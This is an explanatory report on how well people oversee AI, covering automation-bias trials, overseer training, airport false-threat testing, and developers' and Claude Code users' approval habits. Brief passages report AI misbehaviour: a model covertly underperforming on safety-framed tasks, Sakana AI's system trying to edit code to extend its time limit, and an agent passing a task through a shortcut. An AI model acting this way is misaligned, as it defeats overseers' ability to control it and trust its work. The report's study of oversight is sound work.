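Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure is probably too high. The public's count of 1,592 trials roughly matches the total number of easier rounds in which the public received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Participants who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would then be counted as rejecting good advice.

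The evidence from medicine is firmer. In the study of cited sources, physicians who had been wrong on their own took the model's correct advice only 64.3% of the time. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians a language model alongside their usual resources and others the usual resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial's 50 participants had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model working alone scored 16 points above the doctors who didn't have it. The doctors who had it missed most of the possible benefit, either because they distrusted the model or because they didn't use it well.

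A trial in real clinics, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign of copying either. Researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment beforehand, and did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot. The result also doesn't show how those doctors would treat a wrong assessment.

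### Can overseers prevent discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers protect fundamental rights, as the AI Act expects, in hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe an experiment in three steps:

1. In early 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. They became the applicants.
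2. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out.
3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third the generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

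The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals were as likely to follow it as to follow the fair AI. Those who worked without AI somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

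The Joint Research Centre has summarised this result in two ways that seem to conflict but both fit the data. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", whereas EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they followed unfair systems as readily as fair ones. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the AI had no influence. But this small effect always went in the same direction, and over thousands of choices it was enough to reverse the gender gap.

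Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, since most would have earned more by following the AI every time. The professionals' preferences about gender and nationality also influenced their choices, equally whether they used either AI or none, so human review added their biases to the AI's.

The experiment is weaker evidence about people whose job is to prevent discrimination. The professionals received a warning but no instruction to act on it, and they were paid more for picking the applicant who would perform best. Those incentives may still be realistic. In interviews, 13 participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how decisions turned out. An employer could provide both, and could check the totals for men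 and women, which would reveal a bias too small to notice in any single choice.

### What hundreds of experiments add up to

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines whether adding a person to an AI system helps overall, even if people accept some bad advice and reject some good advice. It pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores, so that studies with different scales can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

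People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The second result depended on which was stronger. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

One study tested people on two tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People sorting bird photographs scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with it, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting every AI answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, people may struggle to oversee systems that outperform them.

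Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same team's follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI. By October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the analysis cannot show that the division of labour was the cause. AI agents carried out the search and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual entries may contain mistakes. Still, both main results match those of the first analysis, which has almost no studies in common with this one.

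These experiments measure average performance, so they don't show that employers should remove the human reviewer wherever the AI is stronger. A reviewer who makes ordinary results slightly worse may still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster, and an experiment with a few dozen cases of similar importance can't detect that benefit.

The pooled averages also mostly describe people in their first hour with an unfamiliar tool. A radiologist who has used one for two years may do better, or worse if complacency has set in. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and never told participants whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.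 Results tended to be better in those conditions (*g* = 0.12, against −0.17 without feedback), but neither figure was clearly different from zero, and none of the studies varied feedback deliberately.

### Errors are rarer at work

Experimenters also use far more errors than a good system would make. Only the last row of the table is based on mistakes a real model made.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong |
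|---|---|
| Emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | 57% of those scored |
| Diagnosis by AI-trained physicians | 50% in the flawed-advice group |
| Aircraft recognition (Kahn and colleagues) | 50% |
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 30% after the first ten |
| Lung pathology with a working AI model | 2.3% |

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 readings, 0.2% of the total, the trial recorded harm because a pathologist adopted the model's error.

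High AI error rates in experiments make the average damage per decision look too large. If wrong advice lowers a physician's score on a case by 28 points, as the Pakistani trial may imply, then advice that is wrong 2.3% of the time would lower the average score by only about 0.6 of a point, and the benefit from the other 97.7% could easily outweigh that.

But high error rates in experiments probably also make people look better at catching errors than they would be at work, because people who keep seeing mistakes learn to look for them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. So a catch rate from a test in which half the answers are wrong probably overstates how often people would catch the errors of a system that is wrong once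 in fifty cases. The Dratsch experiment began with ten correct mammogram suggestions to recreate the trust people develop in a reliable system, but they may trust a system far more after months of reliable use.

The choice of participants, by contrast, tends to make automation bias look worse than it is among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. Where experts did something close to their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found a rate of about 7%, counting only clear cases in which the AI's error misled someone. Time pressure did not make such cases more frequent but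 seemed to make them more serious.

These distortions don't cancel out neatly, so a catch rate measured in the laboratory can't be assumed to hold in a hospital or a bank. Experimenters have a practical reason for using so many errors. At the lung model's error rate, they would need almost 4,400 readings to observe 100 wrong outputs. An organisation that handles thousands of cases a week has that volume, so it could measure its own overseers under normal working conditions. It could slip a small number of known errors into the ordinary flow, with a safeguard to remove any that staff miss.

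## Trials of training and of better review methods

An organisation could measure how many errors its staff miss by planting known errors in their ordinary work. Researchers have devoted much less effort to reducing that number than to measuring it. The typical experiment that Berger and colleagues re-examined, for example, offered no practice or feedback. A good trial of a remedy has to count needless corrections as well as caught errors, because many remedies increase both.

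### Teaching people where a system fails

General instruction about AI seems to give limited protection, since the Pakistani physicians had taken a 20-hour course and flawed advice still misled them. Specific instruction looks more promising. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) ran trials with 225 people who used an AI to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Telling people which kinds of case the AI handled well or badly could raise their accuracy. They caught more of its failures and relied on it more where it was strong. Radiologists using the head-scan tool might learn that it tends to miss bleeding after recent surgery. But somebody has to discover that weakness first, and the warning may no longer hold once the supplier changes the model.

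People can also practise on cases where the machine is wrong. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training later checked more of the readings needed to verify the program's advice, though not all of them. The experiment was too small for a good estimate of how many fewer wrong diagnoses people would follow after such training.

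The largest gains from practice were among airport security screeners, who search X-ray images of bags. At a mid-size European airport, 97 screeners practised for about 20 minutes a week on software that made the images harder as each person improved. Another 112 used a conventional program with fewer images. The two groups scored about the same beforehand. After three months the first group led by about one standard deviation, so its average member outscored roughly 85% of the other group. It had also improved at finding threats that were similar but not identical to those in the training. The conventional program produced no improvement even after six months. Searching bags differs from checking an AI's answers, but employers should still note that hours of training are a poor measure of what people have learned.

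### Judging first, and showing doubt

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form an independent view. The remedy is to record a judgement before seeing that answer, then make a final decision. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a judgement first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and the extra step did not lengthen the task. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs on 199 people, who had to decide first, wait for the AI's answer or ask to see it. Together these designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation, but participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

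Whether committing first is worthwhile depends on how often the system errs. Suppose committing first raises the share of errors that reviewers catch by 20 percentage points and the share of correct answers they overturn by one point. In 1,000 cases from a system that is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers would catch four more errors and overturn about ten more correct answers. If the system were wrong 20% of the time, they would catch 40 more errors and overturn eight more correct answers.

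Warnings seem to work better when they concern a particular answer. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who received a general warning were no warier of the biased AI than of the fair one. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search engine. When the search engine began its answers with a phrase like the one in the title, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. More impersonal wording had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance. The method can't help when the model gives a wrong answer confidently.

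### False threats at airport security

Airports have the most developed system for measuring reviewers while they work. Threat image projection adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note that many countries require it. It works as follows:

1. The software adds a false item to 1–4% of bags, choosing the item and its position at random.
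2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was false.
3. If the screener does not respond in time, a message reports the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, describe.
4. After finding a false item, the screener examines the same bag again without it, in case it also contains a real one.
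5. The airport calculates each screener's hit rate, often every six months. Those below a threshold get extra training, and often have to recertify before they return to screening.

Screeners become worse at finding real bombs because these are so rare, and the false ones are meant to counter this. Screeners also get regular breaks. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, quotes the EU rule that screeners must spend at least 10 minutes away from images after reviewing them for 20 minutes.

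According to Airport Suppliers' trade page *Security Training & Consultancy*, the EU pass standard requires screeners to detect at least 75% of 80 false images within four months. This test is fairly rough. If all images were equally hard, a screener who detects 70% of threats in the long run would still pass about one time in five, and one who detects 80% would fail about one time in ten.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, calculated how many false images a screener must see to be scored reliably. They used four years of records from a European airport, covering 1.2 million false images and 728 screeners. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough to compare groups. When a score affects someone's job, they recommend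 at least 0.8, which took 214 images on average. The typical screener saw 345 in six months.

The scores also predicted performance on real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through in their bags, and screeners found 79% of them. A screener whose hit rate on false images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But hit rates were higher on false images than in covert tests, so the scores overstate how well screeners detect real objects. Some false images look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise them. That may also explain why hit rates rose over the four years, so the rise isn't proof that the practice made anyone better. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate nears 90%.

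A company could do the same with AI output. In the earlier example, a reviewer who spends a minute on each case sees 480 a day. If 3% of the cases contained planted errors, that reviewer would see 100 of them in about seven working days. At five minutes per case, it would take about seven weeks.

Airport screening differs from AI oversight in several ways. Airport staff know roughly what a bomb looks like, while an AI system may fail in ways that nobody thought to plant. A fake image of a gun disappears at the press of a button, but a planted error in a loan decision could reach a customer unless the software removes it first. A mistake planted in an agent's work would change every later step, so the test needs a separate copy of the system. The airport data also contain no usable count of false alarms. A company would have to measure those too, or its reviewers could score well by rejecting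 everything.

### What pilots rehearse

Airline pilots practise taking over when a machine fails. European Union rules require them to pass a proficiency check every six months, usually in a simulator, on normal, abnormal and emergency procedures. They also train in a simulator or aircraft at least once a year, on a programme that should cover all major system failures every three years. In the yearly check that renews a pilot's rating for a type of aircraft, the pilot generally has to stay within 100 feet of the right height and 5 knots of the right speed when all engines are working. A pilot whose rating expires before they pass may not use it until they do.

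Regulators cannot easily run a trial in which some airlines skip the training, so the evidence that it helps is indirect. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, presented 18 airline pilots with three emergencies that appear in every training cycle. The pilots responded well when an emergency came the way it does in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when it came unexpectedly. They had practised responding to the problem but not recognising it. Landman and colleagues (2018), in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, found that ten pilots who had trained on unpredictable, varied faults coped better with a surprise than ten who had trained on predictable ones.

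An AI overseer's job is mostly to recognize when something is wrong, so drills should come without notice and take a different form each time. A hospital can build a fairly good simulator for the head-scan tool from old scans, but simulating an agent's work requires a working copy of the databases and accounts it uses, which costs much more. A company may also replace its AI model within months, whereas aircraft change slowly. Each aircraft emergency has an agreed procedure, but a company may never have written down what an overseer should do when an agent misbehaves.

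### Remedies proposed for overseers of agents

A position paper by Mitchell and colleagues collects more than twenty remedies for people who oversee agents, but it gives no effect sizes. Evidence from other settings covers only some of these remedies.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Record a view before seeing the AI's, or see its output only on request | Tested with single pieces of advice, not with agents |
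| Teach people what errors to expect | Tested with single pieces of advice, not with agents |
| Plant known errors | Tested at airports as a measure of skill |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | Normal practice at airports; no effect size for agents |
| Regular work without AI | Resembles pilots' practice; no effect size for agents |
| Ask for approval only of actions that need human judgement; review related changes as one batch; automate simple checks | No effect size |
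| Ask the approver "what evidence would change your mind?" | No effect size |
| Train people to notice their own fatigue | No effect size |
| Keep approval away from people who benefit from it; drop targets for volume | No effect size |
| Track review times and how often people disagree with the agent | No effect size |
| Track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise, and whether an agent's style changes as they tire | New proposals, untested |

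Tracking takes little extra work because the software already records most of the data, but the results can be hard to interpret. If reviewers approve faster and disagree less, they may be tired, or the agent may have improved. Planted errors can help distinguish the two, since alert reviewers would still catch them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their numbers. For example, a reviewer who knows that the employer counts minutes can leave a page open to seem more thorough.

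Reviewers have given some support for limiting what people have to approve. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three specialists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had awarded wrongly, or to concentrate on borderline cases. Faas and colleagues drew twelve suggestions for interface design from the groups' discussions but did not test whether these help reviewers catch more errors.

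### AI help for reviewers

A second AI can point out possible errors for a person to judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. Code is well suited to this method because a reviewer can often run it to check whether a reported bug is real.

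Help is less reliable where nobody can check the answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored model-written proposals. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and the researchers were strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement at 77% by letting other researchers' scores decide each pair. With 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

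The human reviewers agreed more often after talking to each other. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Their agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but part of the rise comes from leaving out doubtful cases, because the second figure counts only strongly confident judgements. Some of the disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean the scores were more accurate, but a ten-minute conversation is easy to try on a difficult decision.

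An AI reviewer may also do worse on safety tasks than on others. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model met about 10% of hidden grading criteria on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research.

### The duty to train staff in Europe

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required AI providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The European Commission then proposed removing this duty from organisations, but Parliament and the member states kept a weaker version, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

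The new text, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces on its *AI literacy* page, requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". The measures must suit people's existing knowledge, the setting and the people on whom the organisation uses the system, and must cover contractors who operate AI on its behalf. Organisations need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, obtain a certificate or use a standard course. The regulator still advises keeping records, because a lack of literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if somebody comes to harm.

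The duty in Article 4 covers much more than specialist systems. OKdiario's *ChatGPT entra en el foco de la normativa europea* gives the European Commission's example of employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate. National authorities have been able to enforce the duty since August 2026. Before the amendment, Commission guidance warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

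A company can therefore comply without measuring a catch rate. Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026), in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, found no published evidence that any literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. They argue that company courses mostly teach people to be productive with AI, while the law is about how systems fail. They propose basic awareness for everyone, training on particular systems for regular users, and a documented assessment of competence for overseers of high-risk systems, repeated at least yearly and whenever the system changes. They want no certificates issued until there is a valid way to measure what people learn.

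A separate part of the Act still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence. But the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

### A programme for one job

The programme below is for a radiologist who uses the head-scan tool. "Tested" means that a trial or a large set of records supports the method somewhere, though not for this job. The durations and pass marks are illustrative.

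| Part | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Known weaknesses, 1 hour | The safety team shows where the tool fails in this hospital, with examples, and repeats the session after each update | Tested on reviews, satellite images and birds |
| Practice, 3 hours | The radiologist reads old scans, including bleeds that the tool missed and false flags, and sees the right answer after each | Tested in part, in a small plant simulation |
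| Entry test | The radiologist has to reach a minimum catch rate and stay below a maximum rate of needless corrections | Untested |
| Reading first | The screen hides the tool's flag until the radiologist has recorded a finding | Tested on veterinary radiologists; it also reduced agreement with correct advice |
| Planted scans | About 3% of the list are old scans that the tool got wrong; the software reveals each one before a report goes out | Tested as a measure of skill at airports; untested as a way to improve it |
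| Weekly practice, 20 minutes | Software picks harder scans as the radiologist improves | Tested on airport screeners |
| Surprise drill, twice a year, 1 hour | The tool goes offline or starts missing one kind of bleed, using old scans | Tested in part, on pilots |
| Reading without the tool, one session a month | The radiologist works through an ordinary list unaided | Untested as a remedy, though doctors who were used to AI in colonoscopy found fewer growths without it |

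Reading each scan before seeing the tool's result will work imperfectly here because the tool also moves flagged scans up the queue, so a scan's position partly reveals that result. The hospital could hide the queue order for a sample of non-urgent scans.

The training and drills would take each radiologist about 21 hours in the first year, most of it weekly practice. A hospital that can't spare that much time could begin with the planted scans, which add little work. A radiologist who reads 40 head scans a day would see 100 planted ones in about four months, enough to give a rough estimate of the catch rate. The hospital could then add the other parts one at a time, with some radiologists starting later than others, to see which parts raise the catch rate.

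## How people oversee AI at work

Trials measure how well people can oversee AI when time is set aside for checking, but at work overseers usually have their own job to finish. Researchers know most about oversight by software developers, who were among the first to use AI agents heavily, and by doctors who have worked with AI for months.

### What developers check and what they skip

In July and August 2025, Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers for about an hour each. All of them used software agents for professional work at least once a week, and 12 used them daily. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that oversight started well before there was any output to check:

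1. Developers set limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete or a file of standing instructions.
2. They planned the task with the agent, split it into small pieces and sometimes wrote the hardest piece of code themselves.
3. While the agent worked, they could watch it and interrupt.
4. Afterwards they reviewed and tested what it had produced.

Most of the developers never looked at an agent's reasoning on their own initiative, and those who did skimmed it. The developers noticed trouble indirectly, such as when a run took unusually long. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

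Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers skipped live monitoring because they gave their agents small, quick tasks. If so, skipping it made sense in mid-2025 but is riskier with agents that work for hours.

How carefully developers reviewed the finished work depended on what it was for. One developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. Between these extremes, developers used four shortcuts, each of which can let errors through.

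| Shortcut | How an error could get through |
|---|---|
| Read the agent's plan and assume that it followed the plan | The agent departs from the plan |
| Treat code that passes its tests as correct | The tests don't cover the fault, or the agent wrote poor tests |
| Skim summaries, file lists and function names | The faulty part looks normal |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The developer can't recognise the fault |

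The last shortcut is the hardest to fix with more effort. One developer released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the answers matched, although two models can make the same mistake.

Reviewing agents' code is also slow. Developers found it harder to understand code they had not written, and one spent "quite a bit of time" on a change as small as a font size. After each correction, they felt they had to check everything again because the agent might have altered other parts.

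The interviews can't show how much damage the shortcuts do, because the developers described their own habits and nobody counted the errors they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, where they had early access to new tools and hardly had to think about cost. Developers with less time or experience may well check less.

### The right number from the wrong method

Checking only the result can fail even when the result is correct. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analysis. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies near a small light to work out how fast they moved with the light on and off. It had to average the speed of each fly, then average across the group.

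The agent's answer was close enough to the correct one to pass. But when the researchers checked its work, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed. The same method would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly.

Passi and Singh divide oversight of agents into three practices. One is post-hoc auditing, in which people wait until an agent has finished and then reconstruct what it did. The laboratory caught the shortcut this way. Auditors need a record they can read, and such records grow quickly. In one experiment Passi and Singh cite, a system of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute, because its explanation may be incomplete or wrong.

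Real-time monitoring means watching for trouble while the agent can still be stopped. Nobody can read everything in time, so the overseer needs a few quick ways to spot errors. The laboratory's lead researcher used a graph of the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds but misses subtler faults. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

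Steering means setting the agent's limits and guiding its plan before it starts, which covers the first two things the developers did. It works only for problems people have foreseen, and only if the agent can't remove the limits. When the company Sakana AI tested a system for automating research, the system hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

This laboratory is a favourable setting for oversight because its staff evaluate agents for a living, know roughly what the answer should be and have time to investigate. They review the agents' work afterwards instead of watching it continuously, so the case is better evidence about auditing than about live monitoring. Its similarities with the developer study aren't independent confirmation, because Samir Passi worked on both.

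Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to make it easier to trace a result back to the steps that produced it. They want organisations that use agents to give overseers time, training and authority, and to secure access to the records after a failure. The fruit-fly case supports the first recommendation most directly, because nobody could have found the shortcut from the final number alone.

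### What people approve

Anthropic's usage data on its coding agent, Claude Code, covers far more people than interviews can. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before acting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

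The 97% figure is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of requests. To test whether people reject the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

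The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also put the commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Auto mode blocked 89%, however long the session had lasted. Anthropic's counts give this breakdown:

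| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had worked alongside auto mode, they would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. They caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check would have been most useful. A person placed behind an automatic filter may add much less protection than one would expect from their catch rate alone.

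The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. Developers guarding their own files might be more careful. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this also tends to make people more careful. Anthropic was also promoting a product, and it does not say how often auto mode or the testers stopped harmless commands in the experiment, so readers cannot work out how much needless interruption would come with the 89%.

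Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work. It also relied on an AI model to grade the harm.

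Anthropic concluded that auto mode was at least as safe as the way people were using permission requests, and made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This division of labour is reasonable if people then have few enough requests to read each one properly.

### Careless approval, or a sensible shift?

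Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the time from when the agent starts working to when it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

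Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In its view, effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. The developer interviews partly support this, since developers put much of their effort into plans and limits. The high rejection rate for plans also partly supports it, since people seem willing to use their judgement when a decision is worth the trouble.

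The interruption figures are less reassuring than they look. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that experienced users don't intervene much more often, and even they leave about 91% of turns alone. Interruptions would probably rise somewhat as users stopped approving each step, even if they paid no more attention, because people who approve each step can object at the next request instead of interrupting.

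By Anthropic's classification, users interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%. Some interrupted because they already had the help they needed. Many interruptions were therefore not attempts to catch an error.

Experience may not have caused the change either. Anthropic's comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

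Watching an agent's results can be enough if people can still undo what it did before they looked. Anthropic had Claude classify about a million actions taken by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For most of the rest, a person who notices a mistake later can still undo it, and approving every step would waste attention. A later check comes too late for the irreversible actions, so a company could block them or send only those to a person for approval.

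People also appeared to be less involved in harder tasks, playing some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but complex tasks leave more room for an early mistake to spread. Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the work later in their own systems, so the actual level of oversight may be higher.

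### Did AI make Polish doctors worse?

Usage data record what people do with an AI system, but not how using it affects their own ability. The best-known evidence of that effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. The tool was on some days and off others, so doctors still did some examinations without it.

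*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided examinations in the three months before an AI tool was introduced with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The margin of error is wide, from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to one of 10.5. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

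Because the study included no centres without AI, its before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed appointments for patients on waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. If doctors were more hurried, or if the new patients had fewer growths, detection would have fallen even without AI. The study had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

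Chance may also have contributed. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, and more ordinary results often follow an unusually good three months. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have risen if nothing else had changed. This supports the AI explanation, but the later patients were also slightly younger, which would tend to lower detection.

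Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, below the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials had found that such tools raise detection by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had become less careful when they used AI as well, or something other than the AI had lowered detection in all examinations.

Even if the AI was responsible, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had an average of about 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to recognise a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and focused when working without the tool. If they lost attention rather than skill, they might recover quickly once the AI is gone, without the practice needed to rebuild a skill.

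### What later studies found

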